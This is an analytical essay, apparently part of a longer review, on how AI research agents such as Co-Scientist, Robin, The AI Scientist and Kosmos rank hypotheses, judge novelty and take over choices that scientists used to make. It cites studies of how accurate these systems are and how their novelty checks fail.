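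Failed experiments removed far more ideas than the literature check did. The 2024 runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered three topics and started with 154 ideas, including a few that the researchers supplied as examples. Of the 146 that passed the literature check, 83 became finished papers, and most of the other 63 were lost because the system could not get the experiments to work. Running the experiments tests feasibility only narrowly, because the result depends on the model's programming skill. It favors ideas that are easy to code, whatever their importance.

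Even if the system relied on these ratings, they would probably be a poor guide. In 2024 Lu and colleagues noted that the model tends to overestimate how interesting, feasible and novel its ideas are, even when prompted to be cautious. One idea was to improve a diffusion model, a type of image-generating AI, by splitting part of it into two branches, one for overall structure and one for detail. The model rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. After the system wrote the paper, its automated reviewer scored it 5 overall and recommended rejection. The researchers thought the direction was interesting and the results were good, but doubted the paper's explanation of why the method worked.

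When a model gives most of its ideas an 8 or a 9, the scores provide little basis for choosing between them. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge has to pick one of the two ideas, even if it would score both highly. There may also be too little variety among the ideas themselves. Lu and colleagues found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas, and any rating method can only select from the ideas that were generated.

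### Tree search in the second version

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) moved most of the selection from ideas to experiments. This second version doesn't need a starting program. The model begins with something like an abstract or a grant proposal, and it can search the literature while forming the idea. It then explores many versions of the experiment in a branching tree, whereas the first version tried a handful one after another.

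Each node in the tree holds one version of the experiment, with its code, results and graphs. If the code crashes or a vision model detects problems in the graphs, the system marks the node as buggy. At each step, the system picks several nodes and creates a new version of each. Sometimes it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, an LLM chooses the most promising working node, based on factors such as performance, how training progressed and graph quality.

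The search has four stages: getting a simple version to work, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and removing or changing parts to see which ones matter. After each stage, an LLM picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. In one example from the *Nature* paper, the system tested the idea that an image classifier would rely less on misleading shortcuts if some of its weights learned more slowly. It started with handwritten digits whose colors revealed the answer. It then tuned the strength of the effect, added a set of bird photographs, and finally varied details such as the length of the warm-up period.

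All the nodes in this example test the same idea, so the tree search selects a way to study shortcuts in image classifiers but doesn't assess whether they are worth studying. The choice at the end of each stage is between versions of one experiment, though Lu and colleagues describe it as pruning less promising avenues of research.

Selecting for good performance also has a risk that selecting ideas doesn't, because the best result from many versions will be partly luck. Yamada and colleagues have the system repeat the best experiments with different random starting points and report the average, which removes some of the luck but doesn't fully correct for having tried many settings on the same data.

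### What the automated reviewer scores

The AI Scientist's most developed judge, the Automated Reviewer, evaluates only finished papers. It follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It scores soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, states its confidence, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It writes five reviews of each paper, and a model in the role of a senior conference official combines them into one decision. Contribution is the score closest to significance, but it rates what the paper achieved, which may differ from how important the question was.

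To validate the automated reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so that guessing scores about 50%. The reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment where two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers. The comparison is approximate because the papers came from different conferences.

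The Automated Reviewer and the human committees scored equally but made opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted. For the human committees, the figures were 17% and 52% respectively. The Automated Reviewer therefore keeps most of the papers a conference would want, but also about half of those it would not. That would suit a first screening, with people checking what passes, but it would be a poor way to choose the few results that deserve more work.

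The choice of model also has a large effect on the reviewer's decisions. In 2024 Lu and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reviewer, and it accepted 95% of the papers the conference had rejected. They had to raise its passing score to 8 to get sensible decisions.

In the AI Scientist's original design, reviews of finished papers go into the archive and can guide later ideas, much as tournament results do in Co-Scientist. Lu and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments to generate all the ideas at once, and saw no drop in the average review score. The reviewer has mainly been used to compare versions of the AI Scientist. Papers score higher with newer models and larger tree searches, but this is good evidence of progress only to the extent that the scores measure quality. The reviewer could also be giving higher scores for better presentation alone.

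### How Kosmos chooses its next analysis

Kosmos makes many small choices about what to pursue, without an explicit ranking. *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025) announced the system in November 2025 as a major upgrade on Robin. It also announced Edison Scientific, the commercial spin-off of FutureHouse that now runs Kosmos. A scientist provides a dataset and a research objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours.

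*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the system of the same name, describes a repeating cycle. Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, each a data analysis or a literature search. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record called the world model, then uses it to propose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches that together cover about 1,500 papers. When the system concludes that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

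In one run, Kosmos made a series of choices that built on each other as it tried to explain why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable in aging. It compared gene activity in these neurons with that in hardier ones, and the gene *Atp10a* stood out. A literature search identified it as the gene for a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fat molecules on the inside of the cell's membrane. Kosmos then found that the gene becomes less active with age and checked whether other flippases make up for the loss. It found that they don't, since nine others declined as well. It proposed that the fat molecules end up on the outside of the neurons, where they signal the brain's immune cells to eat the neurons.

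Each step determined the next, so a different choice after the first comparison could have led to a different report. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs may not reach the same discoveries and that the wording of the objective affects the direction of research. Scientists cannot redirect a run while it is in progress.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and had experts check them by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, but the rate varied by type:

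- 85.5% for statements based on data analysis
- 82.1% for statements based on the literature
- 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined results

The last figure matches 11 correct statements out of 19. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap is still a concern, because a report's interpretive statements explain what its findings mean.

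Mitchener and colleagues think the likely cause is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as strong. In a large dataset, even a tiny difference between two groups of cells can pass this test, even if it has no bearing on why the cells die. An agent that follows up every such difference can spend many cycles on findings that are real but irrelevant. They also report that Kosmos sometimes pursues unexpected directions, overstates its claims, and invents measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

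The accuracy figures can't show how often this happens because, as Mitchener and colleagues point out, they don't measure whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce new or interesting insights. A report containing only true but trivial statements would have scored 100%. The developers hope to train Kosmos to share the "scientific taste" of experts.

The Kosmos paper's evidence on value comes from seven academic groups that worked with the system. The groups reported more valuable findings as a run went on, up to 20 cycles, and estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months. These are collaborators' impressions, and they cover only the lines of analysis Kosmos followed, not those it passed over. Longer runs are not always better. In one 35-cycle run, the researchers preferred the discoveries Kosmos had reported after cycle 8 because those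 formed a more coherent story.

Kosmos users still have to select from its many claims. An average run produces three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method for reliably judging whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, so experts have to do it by hand.

The table sets out the choices that each system makes.

| System | Items compared | Judge | Criteria | What happens to the winner |
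|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, first ranking | Ten disease mechanisms with assays | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in pairs | Biological relevance, simplicity, speed, direct measurement | All candidate drugs target it |
| Robin, second ranking | 30 candidate drugs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in pairs, with a prompt based on experts' choices | Scientific rationale, pharmacological profile, supporting literature | Scientists review the list and test the top candidates |
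| AI Scientist, ideas | Ideas, each rated separately | The model that proposed them | Interestingness, feasibility, novelty | The ratings have no stated effect; ideas that pass the literature check can go on to experiments |
| AI Scientist, second version | Versions of one experiment | An LLM | Performance, training progress, quality of graphs | The next stage starts from it |
| AI Scientist, papers | Finished papers, each scored separately | Automated Reviewer | Soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality | High scores can guide later ideas, though the 2024 experiments skipped this |
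| Kosmos | Possible next tasks, with no explicit ranking | LLMs using the world model | Relevance to the research objective | Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in the next cycle |

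## Which judgments pass to the system and which stay with the scientist

Accounts of these systems usually say that people make the first and last decisions. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, writes that researchers set Co-Scientist's objectives and decide which of its proposals to test. That is accurate, but much of the choosing happens between those decisions. This section separates the process into eight steps and identifies who took each one in the best-known study of each system. For Co-Scientist, that study was a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

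| Step | Co-Scientist, leukemia | Robin, macular degeneration | AI Scientist, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A clinician | Researchers named the disease | Researchers supplied a topic and a starting program |
| Turning it into criteria | Gemini, using prompts that researchers adapted | Developers for the assays; Gemini for the drugs, from experts' choices | Developers |
| Producing candidates | Co-Scientist, from a list of approved drugs | Robin | The AI Scientist |
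| Discarding some | Researchers set cut-offs for scores, some of which came from Gemini | Robin dropped nine of ten mechanisms | A literature check, then failed experiments |
| Ordering the rest | A review score combined with a database score | An LLM judge | No ranking that affects the outcome |
| Deciding how many to show | The study team passed on 30 | Developers set the list at 30 drugs | People see finished papers |
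| Selecting | Oncologists picked five | Researchers took the top five | No human selection |
| Testing | Researchers | Researchers, with Robin analyzing the data | The AI Scientist |

### From 2,300 drugs to five

Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and had it consider them for 34 types of cancer. The system wrote a proposal and a review for each drug-cancer pairing, and in the review it scored the pairing from 1 to 5. Their chart of the scores covers 40,696 pairings, of which 1,778, or about 4%, scored 4 or 5.

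To reach an expert, a pairing also needed a score of at least 0.99 from the Cancer Dependency Map, a public database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive. This score estimates the probability that a cancer cell line depends on the gene the drug targets. The researchers ranked the pairings by combining the two scores, and they don't mention Elo ratings in describing this step. Which pairings were discarded therefore depended both on people, who chose the cut-offs, and on a language model, which produced one of the scores.

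Oncologists then saw the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five for laboratory testing. Earlier steps had cut the list of 2,300 drugs by a factor of about 77, and the oncologists cut it by a further factor of six. These figures exaggerate how much judgment the oncologists gave up, because most of the drugs were probably never serious candidates for leukemia and took little skill to reject. The hard decisions concerned drugs close to the cut-off, and the oncologists saw only the ones that had passed it.

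An expert clinician spent less than an hour on the prompt, and the final review and selection took about three hours. The studies of liver fibrosis and antibiotic resistance took experts a similar amount of time. If the three hours were spent on the 30 candidates, each one got about six minutes. Co-Scientist's output for a single candidate is long. For KIRA6, a compound from a later round, it includes a detailed mechanism, a 13-part experimental plan, separate reviews of correctness and novelty, and a list of criticisms. In six minutes, an oncologist can recognize a drug that leukemia patients could not tolerate, but can't repeat the literature search behind the review. The oncologists made a real choice among the 30 but took much of the assessment of each one on trust.

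Co-Scientist also helped the researchers choose which cells to test. It recommended leukemia cell lines and gave reasons for each, and the researchers used this advice along with a clinician's. The system can suggest experts to review its hypotheses, so a scientist who accepts its suggestions lets it help choose its own reviewers.

### Robin and the AI Scientist

Once Robin had picked a mechanism and ranked the drugs, Ghareeb and colleagues ran the experiments and told it what kind of analysis the data needed. Robin also recommended what to do next. After the first round, it proposed sequencing RNA from the treated cells to see which genes had become more or less active, and the researchers did so. A person decides when a drug candidate is satisfactory and the cycle of proposals and tests can end.

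The AI Scientist leaves people the least to do. After they supply the topic, they don't have to select anything until the paper is finished. This matters less than it would in biology because machine learning experiments can run on a computer without anyone's help. The system can try nearly every idea that passes its literature check, so it has little need to rank ideas. People then choose which of the finished papers to read.

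### The argument that nothing important is delegated

Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist operates under continuous expert oversight, so that scientists always make the final decisions. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that propose and test hypotheses, envisages a similar division of labor. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue, and AI keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. Statements like these suggest an argument that nothing important passes to the system:

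1. The scientist's goal fixes what matters.
2. The ranking judges only how well each hypothesis would serve that goal.
3. A scientist makes the final choice.

If all three premises hold, the system is like the experts in Kitcher's well-ordered science, who estimate a project's chances of success after other people have decided what they want from it.

A research goal usually doesn't specify what would make one answer better than another. For example, the researchers asked Co-Scientist to explain how each drug works, which cancers it might treat and what earlier research had found, but these requests did not specify which patients a new treatment should help.

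Co-Scientist first proposed binimetinib, a melanoma drug, for people with untreated leukemia. After the researchers gave it a detailed list of clinical variables to consider, it instead recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments. One reason was that binimetinib avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines that these patients often take.

Both proposals fit the goal of treating leukemia. Choosing between them is partly a factual question about where the drug would work. It also depends on how much weight to give patients with few options left, which the original goal doesn't specify.

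The claim that the ranking judges only the means to an aim is most plausible when everyone agrees on the aim and can measure progress toward it. Even then, Co-Scientist's reviews can also consider significance. The review of KIRA6 recommends testing it because of its "plausibility, novelty, and potential clinical significance", and gives it a 4. In the earlier round, a 4 was high enough to pass the review cut-off. Significance can therefore enter the ranking through a review even though the default criteria leave it out, and the model decides what counts as significant.

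Robin's choice of mechanism is a harder case. The mechanism determines what researchers learn while looking for a treatment, which matters to anyone who wants to understand the disease as well as treat it. But it could also be seen as only a means to a goal the researchers had already chosen. Because Robin picked phagocytosis, Ghareeb and colleagues sequenced RNA from cells that were engulfing material. They found that one of the drugs had roughly tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, and they now consider the gene a possible drug target. If Robin had picked another mechanism, they would probably be studying different genes. In Kitcher's terms, much of the gene's derived significance in this project comes from a mechanism that an LLM judge selected.

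Scientists made the final choice in the Co-Scientist and Robin studies, but only from the candidates they were shown. A final review works well for removing bad candidates. In a separate exercise, an oncologist screened Co-Scientist's cancer proposals before a panel rated them, and removed bone-strengthening drugs such as pamidronate. Patients whose cancer had spread to their bones had done better on these drugs, but the oncologist concluded that this was mainly because they had fewer complications such as fractures, not because the drugs acted on the cancer itself.

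The same review cannot recover a good candidate that an earlier step removed. The mistake will probably go unnoticed, because laboratories test only the candidates on the list.

This may have happened in the leukemia study. When the oncologists picked their five drugs, they considered how each might affect the bone marrow around the cancer cells. The Cancer Dependency Map's scores come from disabling genes in cancer cells grown in a laboratory, without the surrounding marrow. A drug that works mainly through the marrow would therefore tend to score badly, so the cut-off may have removed some drugs the oncologists would have wanted to see.

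Co-Scientist's safety screen raises the same problem, because scientists can't dispute a wrong flag on a hypothesis they never see. The system does log its activity and reasons, so somebody could check afterward.

### Steering the system and comparing it with human filters

Defenders of the argument can point out that scientists can intervene in the middle steps. Users of Co-Scientist can change the goal after seeing early results, write their own reviews, restrict the literature it uses and enter their own hypotheses in the tournament. An oncologist who is concerned about the bone marrow can add that concern to the preferences.

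Steering can fill gaps in a goal, but it helps less with missing candidates. A scientist has to think of a hypothesis before adding it, and the same LLM judge then ranks it against the others. Steering also takes time, and part of the system's appeal is how little expert time it needs.

Scientists can also keep some candidates out of the ranking. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs for liver fibrosis from his own reading and experience, and Google DeepMind compares them with the three that Co-Scientist picked. Peltz's choices were independent of the system's, so testing both sets allowed a comparison that would have been impossible if he had only chosen from the system's list. A later section covers the laboratory results.

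Another reply is that familiar filters work the same way. A search engine ranks most papers so low that nobody will look at them. A professor who asks a student for the ten best articles on a subject doesn't read the others, and some funders discard the weakest applications before the full panel meets. Human filters can be arbitrary too. The oncologist who removed pamidronate also excluded proposals outside the available reviewers' expertise, however good they were.

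All of this is true, and it shows that delegation is normal and often harmless. But it doesn't show that nothing important is delegated, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

The harm a filter does depends on how good it is and how easily people can correct it. A professor can ask a student why a paper is missing, and over the years learns what that student tends to overlook. Applicants whose proposals a funder discards usually find out, and they can apply elsewhere. When Co-Scientist discards a hypothesis, nobody is there to argue for it. But its logs could make its filtering easier to inspect than a student's, if someone reads them. What a widely used model overlooks could also affect thousands of laboratories, rather than the one where a student works.

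### A narrow goal and an open one

The argument is much stronger for some goals than for others. Gottweis and colleagues describe the unknowns in their drug repurposing task as "constrained" and those in their antibiotic resistance task as "vast and dynamic".

With drug repurposing, people choose the disease, every candidate is on a finite list, and a standard test can show whether a drug stops leukemia cells from growing. The ranking mostly estimates which drugs will pass that test. The scientist can still consider which patients to help when picking from the list. To check the filter, an oncologist could draw 30 rejected drugs at random and see whether any deserved a test.

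The resistance task was to explain why certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, occur in so many species of bacteria. No list of all the possible explanations exists, so a sample of the rejected ones would include only those that Co-Scientist had generated. The explanations can also address different parts of the phenomenon, such as how the DNA gets into a new cell, why it survives there, or which environments bring the species together. Explanations of all three could be true, and ranking them would involve deciding which part is most worth understanding.

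José Penadés, who posed the question, already knew his team's answer from unpublished experiments and recognized it at the top of Co-Scientist's list of five. The episode therefore reveals little about how a scientist without the answer would have chosen. Any of the five explanations might have taken years to test, and Penadés's team had spent most of a decade on theirs. With so much at stake in the first choice and so little evidence to guide it, that scientist would probably have relied on the ranking more than scientists did with the leukemia drugs, and left more of the judgment about what matters to the system.

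Robin's task falls between these two. The aim of treating a disease is fairly narrow, but the choice of mechanism is open. Researchers could narrow the task by choosing the mechanism themselves and leaving Robin to rank the drugs.

### What developers and critics say

*Nature* published a comment titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans* alongside the Co-Scientist and Robin papers. Few of the developers would disagree, but they are less clear about which decisions require a human.

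Google DeepMind says that the challenge for most scientists is knowing which of their many ideas to pursue, and that agents are starting to help with this. That is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists delegate nothing important. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at the company, imagines a future in which people would still judge significance. Machines might make the discoveries, leaving mathematicians to understand them and "to decide what questions are worth pursuing next".

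Some critics worry about how scientists would develop that judgment. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human Led Science* (2026) distinguishes doing science from producing its outputs, and counts developing a sense of which questions matter as part of doing it. A scientist who has only ever picked from shortlists may get too little practice at this. Google DeepMind similarly warns that agents could leave new scientists without the judgment they need to use them well, and suggests that training may need periods without agents. These concerns matter for the defense that a scientist makes the final choice, because that safeguard depends on the scientist's judgment.

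Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that these agents cannot be authors because they cannot be morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what they contributed and answer questions about the research. This rule is reasonable for work that gets done, but it is harder to apply to work that a ranking prevented. The oncologists can explain why they chose five drugs out of 30, but they can't explain why a drug they never saw was left out.

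In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where AI agents read the literature and form hypotheses and human scientists test them. In 21 hours, a system of 950 agents found a previously undescribed pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. One biologist objected that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, according to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. The objection was to the company's claims, but it also matters for ranking, because if candidates are easy to find, much depends on which of them get the months of laboratory work that follow.

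### Whether scientists follow the order they are shown

Letting the system set the order would matter less if scientists regularly overruled it, but there is a general reason to expect some deference. A paper in *Nature*, as described by Scientific American, warned that people tend to credit machines with too much authority, which could cause serious problems in research. Specialists reviewing drugs for a disease they treat may be harder to sway than most people.

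The studies of these systems only hint at which judgments scientists hand over. Ghareeb and colleagues accepted Robin's judgment about which drugs deserved a test, and tested its top five candidates as ranked. For the experiment itself, Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available.

The oncologists in the leukemia study seem to have been more independent. They had their own criteria and preferred drugs that act on several disease processes at once. But Gottweis and colleagues name the five chosen drugs without giving their ranks, so it is unclear how far down the list the oncologists went. In a later round, Co-Scientist ranked drugs that nobody had tried against leukemia, this time without expert feedback or scores from the Cancer Dependency Map. Experts reviewed the list and selected what the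 paper calls the top three. In the liver fibrosis study, experts also selected three top-ranked hypotheses.

Choices like these are ambiguous, because experts who agree with a ranking and experts who defer to it will pick the same candidates. To distinguish the two, researchers could give the same 30 candidates to two groups of oncologists. One group would see them in ranked order with their scores, and the other would see them in random order without scores. If the first group picked far more of the top-ranked drugs than the second, the ranking would be influencing their choices.

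## How the systems judge novelty

Nobody can check directly whether a hypothesis is novel, because that would mean knowing everything that anyone has ever proposed or tested. Reviewers, whether human or machine, check something narrower, and "novel" can then mean three different things:

- New to the model: the language model recalls nothing like the hypothesis from its training.
- Absent from the search: a literature search turned up no paper that contains it.
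- New to specialists: people who work on the subject have never come across it.

Whether an idea appears new often depends on whether it is checked against a model's training data, a literature search or specialists' knowledge. A model's training data end on a certain date, so they exclude later papers. A search can miss earlier work that describes the same idea in different words. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist can overlook earlier work behind paywalls because it relies on open-access literature, and that it lacks access to negative results. Specialists hear about unpublished work and failed experiments, but they may not know that somebody in another field had the same idea years ago.

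A hypothesis can be missing from the published literature but already known to specialists. José Penadés's explanation of how resistance genes spread was unpublished, so Co-Scientist could not have found the finished result in a search, but the specialists who asked the question already knew it. A later section covers a dispute over earlier hints of the result.

Gottweis and colleagues' glossary uses a looser definition of "novel", in which a "novel repurposing candidate" is an existing drug proposed for a disease it is not approved or widely used to treat. Binimetinib could meet that definition for leukemia even though researchers had already given it to leukemia patients in a phase II trial.

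### How each system checks

Co-Scientist checks novelty twice, first from the model's memory and then with a web search. The search may catch an old idea that the model mistook for a new one, but the model discards any new idea it mistakes for an old one before the search, and no later step is designed to bring it back.

The first version of Sakana's AI Scientist uses Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers. According to Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, the model writes a query, reads the titles and abstracts of up to ten results, and can repeat this up to ten times before it labels the idea novel or not. If it reaches no decision, the system treats the idea as not novel and drops it, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found when they surveyed such checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*

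The second version of the AI Scientist has no separate novelty check. The results of the model's searches go into a section on related work, and a person chooses which idea to run. Robin never discards a drug for being unoriginal, since novelty is only one of its judge's criteria.

### Co-Scientist's test on published ideas

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's novelty reviews on 200 research ideas from papers on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before peer review. Because the ideas were already public, a good reviewer should have given them low scores. Without search, the average novelty score was 6.14 out of 10, which the researchers describe as "very likely novel". With search, it was 2.38, or "trivially modified". The 95% confidence intervals, 5.93 to 6.34 and 2.10 to 2.67, are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

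Search helps to catch ideas that are already in print. The score of 6.14 is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the researchers chose papers published after its training data ended. The ideas may well have been missing from that data, and the model's error was to rate them as new to everyone on that basis. A test on older papers would show how well the model recognizes ideas that were in its training data.

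The test also made searching easy, because the researchers set no date limit and the reviewer could find the paper each idea came from. An idea that Co-Scientist produces may instead overlap with several papers, each containing part of it.

The test cannot show whether Co-Scientist recognizes a new idea, because all 200 ideas were old. A reviewer that gave every idea a 2 would have scored slightly better than Co-Scientist did with search, even though it could not tell new ideas from old ones.

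Search also raised the average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46, which makes sense because a paper that reports an idea is evidence both that the idea is old and that it is right. Novelty and plausibility therefore tend to conflict in a ranking. The more support a reviewer finds for a hypothesis, the less new it looks. A hypothesis with no literature behind it may score well for novelty, but the lack of literature is also a reason to doubt it.

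### The KIRA6 review

Co-Scientist's review of KIRA6 shows how it judges a less clear-cut case. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with a build-up of misfolded proteins. The drug came from the later round of the leukemia study, which was limited to untried drugs.

Co-Scientist's review compared the hypothesis with earlier articles. Researchers had already proposed attacking leukemia through its response to misfolded proteins, and one group had targeted IRE1α itself to make the leukemia drug venetoclax work better. Drugs against FLT3, a protein that is often mutated in this leukemia, were also well established. Only the use of KIRA6 in particular, alone or combined with FLT3 drugs, seemed new. Co-Scientist rated this "a moderate level of novelty" and scored it 3.

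That verdict is sensible, and the itemized list makes it easy for a specialist to check. Gottweis and colleagues take it as a sign that the system is reasonably well calibrated about novelty, but one example can't establish calibration. That would take many hypotheses whose novelty had been checked independently.

Co-Scientist's review judged KIRA6 to be new "based on the provided abstracts" and recommended a thorough literature search to confirm it. The review cites nine sources, one of them a commercial laboratory's page about its testing services, so it shows only that a small search did not find the idea. A figure caption in the paper goes further, describing KIRA6 as "completely novel".

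The review lists the idea's strengths as a detailed mechanism, a focus on drug combinations and a clear experimental plan, but an old idea could have all of these. KIRA6 later inhibited several leukemia cell lines in the laboratory, which is evidence about whether the idea was right, not whether it was new.

### Known ideas that passed as new

Beel and colleagues independently tested the AI Scientist. They asked it for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and gave it two seed ideas that they knew were not entirely new. The system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, generated ten more ideas and labeled all 12 novel.

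At least four of the 12 ideas were already known. These included both seed ideas and micro-batching, an established way to train a model on small portions of data at a time. The AI Scientist wrote a paper about one of the seed ideas, e-fold cross-validation, which is a recent method for testing a model with less computation. The paper did not cite the existing papers that used exactly that name, although they were in Semantic Scholar.

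Beel and colleagues think this probably happened because the system matches keywords instead of working out how an idea relates to earlier research. Their trial covered only one topic, one dataset and one starting program, and in earlier tests the system had labeled a few ideas as not novel. They accept that some of the ideas may have been new to recommender systems, even if the techniques came from elsewhere. Nearly every idea also passed the literature check in the developers' own 2024 runs.

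### New ideas that failed

Liu and colleagues tested for the opposite error too. They audited seven existing novelty checks on 1,060 research proposals in AI, using four sets with different right answers:

- For 400 disguised copies, a language model rewrote 100 recent conference papers as proposals, each in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. A check should reject a copy when it can see the original paper, and pass it when the researchers take the original away. The main results cover 380 copies.
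- Another 400 were "later-realized" ideas. A model generated them from papers published in 2025, and researchers went on to publish at least one contribution of each after March 2026. A check that sees only earlier papers should pass them.
- For 160 disputed proposals, a conference reviewer had complained that some earlier paper already contained one of the contributions.
- The last 100 were hybrids, each a later-realized idea with one known contribution added. A check should pass these as well, because most research builds on something known.

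Nearly all the checks used the same judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their results differ mostly because of their procedures. The table gives results for four of the seven, along with ClaimNov, a check that Liu and colleagues designed. CoI-Agent is another system that generates research ideas, and the Si filter comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study of AI-generated ideas.

| Check | Copies rejected, original available | Copies rejected, original removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
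|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 23.9% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95.3% | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| Si filter | 100% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 96.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 96.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

A good check has a high figure in the first column and low ones in the other two. The first column means little alone, because a check can catch every copy by rejecting almost everything, as the Si filter did. Subtracting the last column from the first gives a fairer score, which is 0 for a check that rejects at random and 1 for a perfect one. The AI Scientist's first version scores 0.48, CoI-Agent 0.93 and ClaimNov 0.95. The AI Scientist's second version scores 0.56, but that is only a rough guide, because Liu and colleagues had to add a pass-or-fail verdict that the system doesn't give itself.

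The first version of The AI Scientist correctly rejected all 380 copies but named the original paper in only 292 cases, even though it could name up to three papers each time. It passed 18 of the 100 hybrids. Among the disputed proposals, it rejected 53% of those based on papers the conference had accepted and 40% of those based on papers it had turned down, so its verdicts did not predict which work the conference valued.

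ClaimNov does better on the hybrids, passing 91. It splits a proposal into separate claims, looks for similar claims in earlier papers, and rates from 1 to 5 how fully each match covers the new claim. A judge then decides whether any paper already does substantially what the whole proposal would do. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected any proposal whose central claim appeared in an earlier paper, false alarms on the later-realized ideas rose to 56.8%.

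Differences in setup may explain why Beel and colleagues found the AI Scientist too lenient while Liu and colleagues found it too strict. Beel and colleagues used an older model and a live search of a huge database, where the relevant paper is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues gave the check a short list of related papers, only 20 for the copies, and replaced its keyword search with one that matches meaning. Their audit therefore tests mainly how well a check compares an idea with papers it has found, while Beel and colleagues' trial also tested whether it finds them. The same system can miss a relevant paper and also reject a new idea because of a paper that only resembles it.

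### How new the new ideas were

The false-alarm rates depend on the later-realized ideas being new, which a language model had judged them to be. When people checked 45 of these ideas by hand, they confirmed only 28 as new relative to the earlier papers. After weighting for how they chose the sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the whole set was new. The AI Scientist's first version rejected 11 of the 28 confirmed ideas, a false-alarm rate of 39%, which is lower than 51.8% but still high.

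ClaimNov did worse in the hand check, where it rejected none of the 17 ideas that people judged to be already done. In a separate group of nine ideas that a model had matched to an earlier paper and people agreed were old, a version of ClaimNov caught one. Its success with disguised copies may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles the ordinary case, in which a model arrives at an old idea without copying any particular text. These samples are small, only one person judged each idea, and Liu and colleagues note that experts often disagree about novelty.

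The audit did not include Co-Scientist or Robin. Co-Scientist's code is closed and its web search can't be restricted to a fixed list of papers, while Robin ranks candidates without deciding whether each one is novel. The AI Scientist's poor results and CoI-Agent's better ones therefore don't show how Co-Scientist or Robin would perform.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 AI-generated research documents, rather than rate how new each seemed. The experts judged 24% of the documents to be paraphrases of existing work or to borrow heavily from it. Gupta and Pruthi also asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to confirm the matches. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching such cases. Whether specialists consider an idea new thus depends on how hard they look for earlier versions of it.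 Rating an idea from memory, as experts did in Google's own evaluation, is easier than searching for its source.

### Why novelty is a poor stand-in for significance

Even a perfect novelty check would be little help in identifying which hypotheses deserve testing, because most hypotheses that nobody has proposed are false, trivial or impossible to test.

Suppose a field has 1,000 possible hypotheses, of which 100 are worth testing. Its scientists have already published 80 of those 100, and 90 of the other 900. A perfect novelty check would remove all 170 published hypotheses and leave 830, of which 20 are worth testing. The share of worthwhile hypotheses would fall from 10% to about 2%. The check would still save a laboratory from unknowingly repeating old work, but passing it would not be evidence that a hypothesis is worth testing.

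Unpublished negative results make this worse. If three laboratories have tried an idea, seen it fail and published nothing, the idea will look new in a literature search. A specialist might have heard about the failures and could warn against a fourth attempt.

Novel hypotheses are also easy to produce. Once researchers have shown that a protein matters in a disease, each untried drug that blocks it yields a new hypothesis, and so does each combination of those drugs. The proposal to test KIRA6 was new in roughly this way. The case for it came largely from earlier work on IRE1α, the part of the proposal that Co-Scientist marked as already explored.

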